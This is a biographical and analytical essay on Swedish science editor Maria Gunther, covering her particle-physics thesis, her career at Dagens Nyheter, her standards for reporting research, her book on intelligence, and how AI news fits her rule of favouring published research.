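# Maria Gunther, science editor at Dagens Nyheter

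## From particle physics to the science desk

Maria Gunther (born 1968), who also uses the name Maria Gunther Axelsson, is a Swedish science journalist with a doctorate in particle physics. Since 2013 she has been science editor (*vetenskapsredaktör*) at Dagens Nyheter (DN), a national morning newspaper in Stockholm. On its Bonnier Rights author page, *Maria Gunther*, the publisher of her book *Smart* (2020) calls DN Sweden's largest morning paper. The Bonnier group owns both the publisher and the newspaper.

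A science editor at DN both plans and reports. Gunther edits the science pages every week and plans their articles, her then colleague Amina Manzoor told Strand Lundberg (2017) in *Årets folkbildare 2016*, an interview for the magazine of Vetenskap och Folkbildning (VoF), a Swedish association that promotes public education in science. Some material comes from tips and conferences, and much comes from the big scientific journals, which tell the desk in advance what they will publish. Journals normally publish a study only after peer review, in which other researchers check it and can ask for changes. A preprint is a paper that researchers make public before that review, so a reporter covering one must judge it without the reviewers' help.

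### Uppsala and CERN

Gunther took the science programme at high school in Örebro and planned to study at Chalmers, the technical university in Gothenburg. In the spring of 1987, Uppsala's engineering school sent students finishing science and technology programmes a magazine containing a physicists' joke: "Uppsala is like Paris, but with a higher density." Gunther recalls in Uppsala University's *Alumnus of the Year on choosing wrong and ending up right* (2026), an interview marking the award, that she applied solely because of that sentence. She studied engineering physics at Uppsala from 1988 to 1993, specialising in radiation sciences, and enjoyed being an engineer in a town full of humanities students.

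Sweden was in recession when she finished, and she found no jobs to apply for, so she stayed on for a doctorate. The university lists the subject as radiation physics, while Gunther calls it experimental particle physics. Much of the work took place at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva.

The United States was then building what would have been the world's largest accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, the year Gunther received her engineering degree. She recalls that half of the world's jobs for particle physicists disappeared at once. Her figure is from memory, but the cancellation did reduce the number of jobs. CERN's next accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), was still under construction in 2003, five years after she finished her doctorate.

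### What the thesis measured

Gunther wrote *Production asymmetry of strange quarks in electron-positron annihilation at LEP* (Axelsson, 1998) under her longer name. It examines a slight imbalance in how certain particles fly apart.

LEP, the collider then running at CERN, smashed electrons head-on into positrons, their antiparticles. At the right energy, the two annihilate and form a Z0, a heavy particle that carries the weak nuclear force. The Z0 breaks up at once, often into a quark and an antiquark that fly off in opposite directions. Quarks come in several types. Up and down quarks make up protons and neutrons, and the strange quark is a heavier relative of the down quark.

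Call the direction in which the electron was travelling "forward". If the weak force worked identically in a mirror image of the world, as many quarks would go forward as backward. It doesn't, and as Migliore, in *Heavy quark asymmetries with DELPHI*, explains, the result is a surplus in the forward direction. Physicists write the surplus as

A = (F − B) / (F + B)

where F and B are the numbers of quarks going forward and backward. For strange quarks Gunther got 0.105, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.016. That means roughly 55 of every 100 strange quarks went forward and 45 went backward.

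Strange quarks are hard to identify because a quark turns into a spray of other particles before it reaches any instrument. A strange quark often ends up inside a fast kaon, and the kaon's electric charge shows whether it contains a strange quark or a strange antiquark. Gunther worked with DELPHI, one of the detectors at LEP, which was well equipped to find kaons. A fast charged particle passing through DELPHI's ring-imaging Cherenkov detectors gives off a cone of light. The angle of the cone gives the particle's speed, which can be combined with its momentum to find its mass and distinguish a kaon from the much more common pion.

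This still leaves a very mixed sample. In DELPHI's published work on the same question, only 43% of the events selected by their kaons really came from strange quarks, according to *Precision Electroweak Measurements on the Z Resonance*, a review of the field. Other quarks produce kaons too, and some pions are mistaken for kaons. Gunther therefore used the kaon's momentum to calculate the probability that an event belonged to each of six classes, rather than labelling it as strange or not. Five of the classes were for the quark types that a Z0 can produce, and the sixth was for misidentified particles. She then looked for the asymmetry value that made the observed pattern most likely. Her data were 1.4 million Z0 decays that DELPHI had recorded in 1994.

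According to the abstract, this was the most precise measurement of the strange quark's asymmetry then available. The DELPHI group's earlier attempt, *First Measurement of the Strange Quark Asymmetry at the Z(0) Peak*, gave 0.131 with a statistical uncertainty of 0.035, from 718,000 decays. Gunther had about twice as many decays and less than half the uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so doubling the data would only have brought 0.035 down to about 0.025. The rest of the improvement must have come from getting more out of each event, whether through the detector or the analysis.

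Gunther's measurement tested the theoretical prediction that the down, strange and bottom quarks all couple to the Z0 in exactly the same way, despite their very different masses. Physicists had already measured the bottom quark's asymmetry, and her value for the strange quark agreed with it, as predicted. The test was fairly loose, because her uncertainty was about 15% of the value and a difference of a few per cent between the two quarks would not have shown up.

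*Measurement of the strange quark asymmetry at the Z{0} peak* (Botner, De Angelis and colleagues, 1996), a CERN record, lists ten authors, including an "M. Günther" who is probably Gunther. The DELPHI collaboration later repeated the measurement with 3.2 million events from 1992 to 1995 and reported the results in *Measurement of the strange quark forward-backward asymmetry around the Z0 peak* (Abreu et al., 2000). Review and publication took a little over seven months. The journal received the paper on 8 October 1999, got a revised version in February and put it online on 18 May 2000. Physicists are still analysing the detector's data, as *Forward-Backward Asymmetries from Bottom Flux Correlators with DELPHI Open Data* (2026) shows.

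### Programming, journalism and a grid of computers

By the time the larger DELPHI result came out, Gunther had left physics. The first IT boom was starting when she defended her thesis in 1998, and there were plenty of jobs in IT, unlike in particle physics. She worked as a systems developer and IT consultant until the bubble burst shortly after the turn of the millennium and left her unemployed. She then took a one-year extension course in journalism at Uppsala University, finishing in 2003. She first came to DN's newsroom as an intern during the course.

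After the course, and before starting her newspaper career, she returned to Uppsala's Department of Radiation Sciences in 2003 to work with NorduGrid, a project that linked computers across the Nordic countries so that scientists could run very large calculations. High-energy physicists started the project in 2001, according to CERN's *Uppsala University, Department of Physics and Astronomy (UU)*.

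The Nordic physicists were worried about how much data the LHC would produce. In *The NorduGrid architecture and tools*, Eerola, Kónya and colleagues expected 40 million collisions a second in each detector. Filters would keep fewer than a thousand of these, but each experiment would still produce about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of raw data a year. The physicists wanted to find out whether they could spread the processing over computers that their institutions already had.

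In outline, a physicist wrote a short description of a job, listing the program to run, the data it needed and any requirements such as disk space. Software on the physicist's own machine checked what the clusters in the network had available and sent the job to a suitable one. A front-end computer at that cluster fetched the input files, put the job in the local queue and afterwards sent the results where the user wanted them or kept them for the user to collect. The system erased results left there after 24 hours.

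The physicists had hoped to avoid writing software. But the Globus Toolkit, the standard set of tools at the time, had nothing for matching jobs to computers, and a European project's alternative did all the matching at a central point, which they expected to become a bottleneck. NorduGrid did the matching on each user's machine, so the network had no central point that could get overloaded or fail, and the owners of the clusters kept full control over them. By 2003 it ran on everything from small university test clusters to large installations at supercomputer centres (Smirnova, Eerola and colleagues, *The NorduGrid architecture and middleware for scientific applications*, 2003).

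Two of Eerola's co-authors, Tord Ekelöf and Mattias Ellert, worked in the department that Gunther rejoined. Gunther is not an author of the paper, and her exact part in the project is unclear. A particle physicist who had spent several years developing computer systems would have been useful there.

Gunther says she then decided to concentrate fully on journalism, though the dates do not fit that account neatly. She lived in Vienna from 2005 to 2011, and in 2010 and 2011 she worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an independent international research institute outside the city. Uppsala University describes her work there only as "climate research". The institute's catalogue for the period, IIASA's *Items where Year is 2011*, includes modelling of the cheapest ways to cut air pollution and greenhouse gases in Europe, but nothing ties Gunther to that work.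 Bonnier Rights calls her a former climate researcher, referring to a post she held for two years at most, well after she trained as a journalist.

### "Choosing wrong"

Gunther calls her career "choosing wrong", because she always seemed to pick industries "that were just starting to go downhill". She lectured on the idea when engineering physics at Uppsala turned fifty, and returned to it repeatedly in the 2026 interview. Particle physics lost its Texas accelerator while she was a doctoral student. The IT industry crashed a few years after she joined it. Journalism had lots of jobs in the early 2000s, but then people stopped wanting to buy newspapers.

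It's a good joke, and the timing was bad, but each choice seems reasonable given what she could have known. A new engineer with no job offers in 1993 had decent reasons to start a doctorate, as did a new doctor of physics in 1998 to go into IT. The downturns mostly explain why she left or changed course, and less why she ended up in journalism. An unemployed programmer in the early 2000s could have retrained for many other jobs. Gunther says journalism suited her because she is curious about how the world works and likes telling people about it. She also thinks she gets closer to the research front as a reporter than she did as a researcher, because she can speak to a microbiologist one day and an astronomer the next.

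She also draws a more cheerful lesson, that a degree like engineering physics always lets you move into something else. Her own career fits this, but the claim calls for some caution. She was speaking to the university that awarded her degree and had just honoured her, and engineering physicists whose career changes went badly are less likely to be interviewed.

### Dagens Nyheter

Her supervisor during the internship was Karin Bojs, who ran DN's science desk for nearly two decades, according to Goodreads' *Karin Bojs*. Bojs has an honorary doctorate from Stockholm University and won the August Prize, a major Swedish literary award, in 2015 for *My European Family*. Gunther says she learned a lot from Bojs. After the internship she got temporary jobs and freelance assignments, and when Bojs left in 2013, about ten years after the course, Gunther took over. Dagens Nyheter (2013) also announced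 Peter Wolodarski as the proposed editor-in-chief from 1 March that year, but there is no sign that the two appointments were connected.

At first Gunther was the only person at DN writing about science. Around New Year 2016 the paper hired Manzoor as a medical reporter. Gunther had the weekly science pages, while Manzoor sat closer to the news desk and wrote mainly news, with occasional features for the Saturday magazine and science articles for Sundays. Manzoor described a constant flood of tips, studies, reports and press releases, and said it took a lot of time to read a study closely enough to decide whether it deserved an article. A second person therefore gave DN more articles and also more time for this reading, including for stories it turned down.

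Strand Lundberg, who chaired VoF, wrote that DN was expanding its science coverage while other newsrooms were cutting theirs. She was explaining why VoF had just given the science desk a prize, and she gave no figures for the other newsrooms, but DN did hire for the desk. Gunther included journalism in her list of declining industries, which is odd because her own part of it grew.

In 2026 Gunther called the desk "a whole department", but gave no head count. Her colleagues by then included another medical reporter, Anna Bratt. She attributes the favourable conditions to DN's large audience, which makes researchers willing to talk to its reporters, and to the importance and space the paper gives science coverage.

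## How Gunther thinks science should be reported

Gunther has described her standards in two short interviews, one with VoF's magazine in 2017 and one with Uppsala University in 2026. She mostly states them without arguing for them, so some of the reasons below are the obvious ones for a newspaper rather than ones she has given.

### Simple, but not wrong

Gunther told Uppsala University that an article has to be simple enough for readers to understand, "but it must not be wrong". Every popular account of research leaves most of it out, so she must mean that what it keeps has to be true.

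Her description of her own thesis in the same interview is a good example. She calls strange quarks a heavier variant of the particles that make up protons and neutrons. This skips the electric charges, the weak force and everything she measured, but a reader who later studied physics would have nothing to unlearn. The familiar picture of an atom as a tiny solar system is just as simple but fails her test, because electrons don't travel in definite orbits.

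The rule is harder to follow when a result is uncertain. Suppose a study finds that a food slightly raises the risk of a disease, with a wide margin of error. Leaving out the margin saves scarce space on a newspaper page and makes the sentence easier to read, but it also makes the sentence wrong, because readers will mistake a tentative result for an established one.

### Which research gets into the paper

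Gunther told Strand Lundberg that DN's science desk writes about subjects that are exciting, relevant and interesting to its readers. These include breakthroughs and new studies, but also news events, books, films, current debates and problems facing society. She wants the research to be well conducted, reviewed and almost always published. She makes an exception for investigations of research fraud and similar matters.

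She introduces this rule with "of course" and gives no argument for it. The usual argument is that a reporter with a day or two can't redo the analysis in a paper, and that a doctorate in particle physics is of limited help in judging a vaccine trial. Reviewers from the field are more likely to notice a missing control group or a badly chosen statistical test. But they normally judge the manuscript without repeating the experiment, so a poor study can still get through. This is presumably why she lists "well conducted" as a separate condition, which means that someone at the newspaper has to read the study.

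Waiting for review and publication delays reporting. For the larger DELPHI measurement, they took more than seven months, which did no harm because nobody urgently needed to know the strange quark's asymmetry. In an epidemic, such a delay could matter a great deal. Gunther's "almost always" leaves some room for such cases, though she doesn't say what would justify an exception.

Fraud needs an exception because the published paper may itself be in doubt. The main Swedish example in 2016 was Paolo Macchiarini, a surgeon at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm who had implanted artificial windpipes in patients, most of whom later died. The medical journal The Lancet published a paper on the first of these operations in 2011 and retracted it only in 2018. A reporter who trusted peer review completely would have had no story. VoF praised DN's desk for its coverage of the scandal but did not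 say how Gunther and the medical reporter Amina Manzoor had divided the work.

Manzoor answered some of the questions herself. She tries to start from what interests the public, which isn't always what interests her, and has found that readers sometimes greatly appreciate things she considers obvious. She finds it difficult to refuse to write about a bad study when all the other newspapers have covered it, but says DN's editors trust the desk's judgement in such cases. She describes covering the Zika virus as a balance between reporting on babies born with microcephaly (abnormally small heads) and not frightening people. She is also the one who brings up mistakes, saying that the two of them aren't infallible and have to admit their errors and hopefully learn from them.

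### Where the stories come from

When the big journals give Gunther's desk advance notice of a paper, they usually impose an embargo, which lets reporters read the paper early if they agree to publish nothing before a set time. This suits Gunther's standards because reporters can use those days to read the study and call researchers who weren't involved. It also gives competing newsrooms the same material at the same time, and gives the journals considerable influence over what counts as science news that week.

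Other ideas come from the desk's networks, through Twitter (now X), email and blogs, and from conferences. Gunther singles out the annual February meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). She says it always produces good ideas because it shows what the world's largest scientific society thinks is worth presenting and watching. The AAAS also publishes *Science*, one of the biggest journals, so the meeting and the journals are not fully independent sources. A desk that relied only on them would mostly cover what leading scientific institutions want covered. Tips and stories that the desk starts itself can help it avoid this.

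Stories of the second kind take time and deep knowledge. Vetenskap & Allmänhet (2019), a Swedish association that promotes dialogue between researchers and the public, reported that several science journalists wanted to do more investigative work, which it described as a neglected part of their field. The journalists also had very high trust in research, generally more in the natural sciences than in the social sciences and humanities. High trust is reasonable for people who read studies for a living, but it could make them slower to look for misconduct.

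### Answering the misuse of science

Gunther gets a lot of email from people who don't believe in climate change or evolution. She thinks a science journalist should take on disinformation openly, and calls this "a job that never ends". She does it by explaining how research works and what it can and can't show about the world. She admits she sometimes gets a bit sick of it, but she likes the challenge and dislikes seeing science misused.

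Although admitting the limits of scientific knowledge gives conspiracy theorists something to quote, a journalist who overstates what researchers know will eventually have to take something back, and readers who were already suspicious will remember it. Gunther doesn't say this, but it follows fairly directly from her rule about correctness. She doesn't claim that such explanations persuade the people who send the emails, and they may do more for readers who haven't made up their minds.

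Her best-documented attempt concerns *Livet med kvantfysiska glasögon* ("Life through quantum physics glasses"), a book that topped Swedish sales lists in the summer of 2016. On 22 August, DN published her examination of it under a headline that translates as "Researchers dismiss bestseller – lacks scientific support". According to the article's introduction, the book claimed that quantum physics can change our lives and promised miracles on a scientific basis. Gunther concluded that it rested on "gross misunderstandings and misinterpretations" of quantum physics and other science.

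Strand Lundberg quotes the headline and introduction, which don't name particular errors or give the researchers' answers one by one. The general objection to using quantum physics as a guide to living is well known, however. Quantum physics describes matter as having wave properties, with a wavelength

λ = h / (mv)

where h is Planck's constant (a very small fixed number), m is the mass of the object and v its speed. For an electron moving at 1,000 kilometres a second, the wavelength is several times the width of a hydrogen atom, and the wave behaviour matters a lot. For a person weighing 70 kilograms and strolling at one metre a second, it is about 10⁻³⁵ metres, some hundred billion billion times smaller than a proton. No instrument could detect it. Quantum physics still applies to the atoms in the person's body, and chemistry depends on it, but people don't behave like electrons.

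Self-help books in this genre also often take the idea that observing a particle affects it to mean that thoughts shape reality. In physics, though, an observation is an interaction with something like a detector, which works whether or not anyone is present. A few physicists have speculated that consciousness plays a part. Even if it did, nobody could use it to bring about a miracle, because the theory gives only the probability of each outcome and no way to choose one.

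Popular books aren't peer reviewed, so Gunther's standard for research would have given her no reason to write about this one. But her list of suitable subjects includes new books, and she asked researchers about the content, which gave the book something like the review it had missed. Debunking a claim always risks advertising it, but the risk was small here because the book was already at the top of the bestseller lists.

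The article spread widely. Strand Lundberg writes that one effect was that booksellers moved the book from "Psychology" to "Philosophy & religion". The change was modest, since the book stayed on sale, but sensible, because psychology is a science and the old label implied that the book's contents were scientific. Strand Lundberg, whose association had just honoured the desk, doesn't name the booksellers or mention any reply from the book's author or publisher.

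### Gravitational waves

When asked about research news from 2016, Gunther chose the discovery of gravitational waves by LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States. She called it the year's biggest scientific breakthrough and said it was very special to be at the press conference.

Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime, which Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. As LIGO's *Gravitational Waves Detected 100 Years After Einstein's Prediction* (2016) announced on 11 February, scientists had now observed them for the first time, in a signal from two colliding black holes. Each LIGO detector has two arms, four kilometres long and at right angles to each other, with laser light bouncing along them. A passing wave stretches one arm slightly while it squeezes the other, and the returning beams fall out of step. The size of the wave is

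h = ΔL / L

where L is the length of an arm and ΔL the difference that the wave makes between the two. (This h has nothing to do with Planck's constant.) At its strongest the signal reached about 10⁻²¹, so the arms differed by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, a few hundred times less than the width of a proton. A passing lorry shakes the ground by far more than that. The physicists could believe the signal because both detectors, about 3,000 kilometres apart, had recorded the same pattern within a hundredth of a second.

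The LIGO team had detected gravitational waves in September 2015 and spent the next five months checking the result and getting it through peer review. *Gravitational Waves Detected 100 Years After Einstein's Prediction* (2016), a collection of press material from Caltech, shows that the paper came out in *Physical Review Letters* on the day of the press conference. A reporter with Gunther's standards could therefore cover the announcement as news. Her ranking of the discovery also held up well, since three of LIGO's founders and leaders received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2017.

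Gunther doesn't say which press conference she attended. The American one was at the National Press Club in Washington, and LIGO's European partners made the announcement from Cascina, Italy. Washington seems more likely, because the AAAS opened its annual meeting there on the same day.

### Two awards

VoF named DN's science desk, which then consisted of Gunther and Manzoor, *Årets folkbildare* (popular educator of the year) for 2016. The prize was 25,000 kronor. VoF wrote that Manzoor's articles had become an important complement to Gunther's, and that several of the desk's pieces were among the paper's most read and had spread widely on social media. It also praised the two for writing in language anyone could understand, whatever their education, and for explaining the difference between a scientific consensus and a single study.

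That last point addresses a weakness in any rule that favours published research. A reviewed study can be well conducted and still be wrong, and a reader who meets a new one every week may conclude that scientists keep changing their minds. Telling readers how a study fits with earlier ones helps with this. VoF picked out two big stories, Zika and Macchiarini, and both were medical, so the award reflects the work of the desk as a whole more than Gunther's own articles.

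Uppsala University named Gunther its Alumnus of the Year for 2026, calling her one of Sweden's most important voices for science, critical thinking and popular education. In its citation, the university credited her with a "pivotal role" in combating disinformation, resistance to facts and pseudoscience, and described her texts as balanced, educational and anchored in scientific method. It also praised her courage in taking up difficult questions but didn't specify which ones.

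Anyone connected with the university can nominate a candidate. The Vice-Chancellor chooses the winner after suggestions from a group that includes university managers, student unions and alumni associations, according to Uppsala University's *Alumnus of the Year*. The winner should be a good role model for students, should have achieved something notable and must have studied at Uppsala for at least four semesters. Close ties to the university count in a candidate's favour, and Gunther has worked and lectured there since her doctorate. These criteria are for honouring a career and don't require the group to compare her articles with those of other science journalists.

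The university has rewarded similar work before. Emma Frans, a science writer with a doctorate in medical epidemiology, won in 2019 for her efforts to help people resist misleading facts and fake news. Fredrik Lindström, a comedian and language historian, won in 2024 for his contribution to public education.

Laureates usually give a public lecture. Gunther had not yet given hers when the university interviewed her, but she said it would be about how to inspire trust at a time of so much fake news. The 2021 and 2022 laureates spoke in the autumn of their award year, but the university scheduled Svante Pääbo, the 2023 laureate, for February 2024. The event for the 2025 laureate, Gunilla Osswald, was a panel discussion on 20 January 2026, according to Uppsala University's *From lab to patient benefit* (2026). A date in early 2027 for Gunther's lecture would fit the more recent pattern.

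## The book Smart and the reporting on artificial intelligence

*Smart*, Gunther's book about intelligence research, came out on 30 April 2020, and the publisher has sold the Estonian rights to Tänapäev. In Bonnier Rights' description of the book for foreign buyers, the publisher promises that Gunther will debunk myths, question poor research and discuss the ethics of the field. It also asks what the latest research shows about intelligence, what intelligence tests actually measure, and whether researchers are free to study anything when the results could be dangerous.

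The accessible record includes neither Gunther's answers nor reviewers' assessments of them. The arguments below are standard in the field, and she may or may not share them.

### What an IQ test measures

The publisher introduces Gunther as a former member of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an approved intelligence test. It doesn't explain why she joined or left. Being in the top 2% is a matter of rank, and so is every IQ score. Test makers try the tasks on a large sample of people and then convert a person's raw result x into

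IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

where m is the average result for people of the same age and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread. On this scale Mensa's limit is about 131. Someone with an IQ of 140 doesn't have twice as much of anything as someone with 70. The scores also wobble: even on a good test, the typical error is about four or five points, so a person near Mensa's limit could pass one day and fail on another.

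During the twentieth century, people in many countries got better at IQ tests, by roughly three points a decade, and test makers had to keep resetting the average to 100. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. A population's genes can't change that fast, so the causes must lie mostly in things like schooling and nutrition.

IQ tests measure more than how good people are at IQ tests, contrary to a common complaint that Bonnier Rights mentions. IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.5 with school grades, so they account for about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in grades. That is a lot for a test that takes an hour or two. Effort, teaching, health, luck and other factors account for the rest.

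In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. The same is true of tasks in intelligence tests, even ones as different as defining words and rotating shapes in one's head. Spearman explained the pattern with a single general ability, which he called *g*. But in 1916 another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the pattern would also appear without a general ability if each task drew on many small, separate abilities and any two tasks shared some of them. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, so psychologists still disagree about what a test measures even when it predicts grades quite well.

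The publisher also presents emotional intelligence, the ability to understand and handle feelings, as a challenge to the idea of intelligence. Part of that dispute is about what the word "intelligence" means. The skill fits into Spearman's scheme if people who read emotions well also tend to do well on other mental tasks. Otherwise it may still be valuable, but psychologists would need another reason to call it intelligence.

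### Whether researchers may study anything

According to the publisher, people have used intelligence research for both good and bad, including politically, to highlight differences between groups. Alfred Binet, for example, designed the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help. In Sweden, the state opened an institute for racial biology in Uppsala in 1922, and about 63,000 people were sterilised, many under pressure, under laws in force from 1935 to 1975. Supposed feeble-mindedness was one of the legal grounds.

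Much of the political misuse rests on a mistake about heritability, the share of the differences within a group that comes from genetic differences. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained the mistake with the example of a handful of mixed seed, half sown in rich soil and half in poor soil. The differences in height within each plot are entirely genetic, because the plants share the same soil, but the difference in average height between the plots is entirely due to the soil. A high heritability of IQ within groups therefore doesn't show that a gap between two groups is genetic.

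Ethics committees do less about this than one might expect. Under American federal rules, they weigh the risks to participants but not the possible long-range effects of the findings on public policy. Under Swedish law, they likewise weigh a study's scientific value against the risks to participants. A study could therefore treat its participants well and pass review, yet produce findings that politicians could use against the group those participants belong to.

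Flynn's own work is a good argument for leaving researchers free. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that genes probably explained part of the gap in test scores between black and white Americans. Flynn thought Jensen was wrong, and while searching old test data for evidence he came across the rise in scores. The rise showed that the environment can produce gaps as large as the one Jensen was trying to explain. Flynn would have had no reason to search for that evidence if the subject had been off limits.

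The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued the other side, that researchers may have a duty to leave some questions alone. He reasoned that people accept evidence that fits their prejudices more readily than evidence against them, so even honest research can leave a disadvantaged group worse off. He didn't want a ban, because it would make the claims look like suppressed truths. Much depends on whether a refutation reaches as many people as the original claim. Flynn's refutation took well over a decade, and science journalists have some influence over how widely claims and refutations spread.

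### Hawking's warning

Artificial intelligence enters the publisher's description once, as a reason to read the book now. Bonnier Rights writes that the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in his final years of "artificial and alien intelligence being real and a substantial threat to society". These are the publisher's words, not Gunther's. The questions in the description are about human intelligence, and whether the book itself discusses machines remains unknown. (The historian David Brydan's book, also called *Smart*, is a different work. Pan Macmillan does mention artificial intelligence in its synopsis of that one, as a worry for jobs, societies and the survival of the species.)

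The publisher has combined two warnings. Hawking said in 2014 that a full artificial intelligence could redesign itself ever faster, while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't keep up. He later added that the danger was a very capable machine whose goals differ from ours, which could do great harm without malice. He also worried that meeting aliens might go as badly for us as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. He thought that aliens probably exist but had no evidence of any, so calling them "real" is too strong.

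Using Hawking's warning to advertise a book about IQ is a bit of a stretch, because he was concerned with what a machine could do in the world, and an IQ score is a poor guide to that. The score compares a person with others of the same age, and it predicts other abilities because human abilities tend to go together. But a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. A program's training data may also have included the test questions, or very similar ones, which would spoil the result just as seeing the answers beforehand would for a person.

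### AI news and the rule about published research

The accessible sources don't include Gunther's coverage of AI for DN. AI doesn't come up in her interviews with Strand Lundberg and Uppsala University either, but both were short and mostly about other things. None of this is evidence of what she thinks about the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it.

Her general rule is that research should be well conducted, reviewed and almost always published. Much AI news comes as preprints or company announcements, but several major stories still fit her criteria. Google DeepMind described AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, in a reviewed paper in *Nature* in January 2016, before the match against Lee Sedol. The 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry rewarded AI work that journals had published years earlier. The open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training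 the most powerful AI systems wasn't research, but Gunther's list of suitable subjects includes current debates.

ChatGPT is a harder case because OpenAI released it in November 2022 with a blog post and no reviewed paper. A newspaper could report the launch as news, and a reporter could try the program and describe what happened. But a company's claims about how well its model performs are research claims, and outsiders often can't check them. A few months later, OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size and how the company had trained it, so reviewers could have done little to check it.

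A reporter who waits for peer review can also miss the story. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with a preprint in January 2025, and technology shares fell sharply within days. *Nature* published the reviewed paper in September. The delay was about the same as for the larger DELPHI measurement of strange quarks, but this time a great many people wanted to know about the work immediately. A reporter can cover the preprint, state that it is a preprint, and ask researchers outside the company to read it, which amounts to a quick, informal review.

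In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that he had used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers. A known formula estimates how many primes there are up to a number x, and the hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000.

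Many Swedish-speaking readers got the news through an agency story. Ålandstidningen published it online early on 21 November under the headline *Historiskt matematiskt problem påstås lösts med AI* (2026), or "Historic mathematical problem said to be solved with AI". "Said to be" is sensible wording for a reporter who has an announcement and a few hours to work with. The introduction attributes the result to the Anthropic mathematician.

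Mathematicians have reason to be careful about announcing proofs. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in June 1993, but a reviewer then found a gap that took him until September 1994 to repair. A newspaper that called the problem solved in the summer of 1993 would have been wrong for more than a year. Review doesn't always settle whether a proof is correct. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales was not satisfied, and in 2014 he and his colleagues completed a version of the proof that a computer could check line by line.

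A mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, unlike a medical paper, which describes an experiment that the reviewers didn't see. If mathematicians translate the proof into a formal language, a proof checker can test every step, which referees don't normally manage. Gunther's "almost always" could reasonably cover such a proof even if no journal has published it yet. The reporter would still have to ask a mathematician whether the statement in the computer file is the famous problem, since a proof checker will also confirm a valid proof of a different statement.
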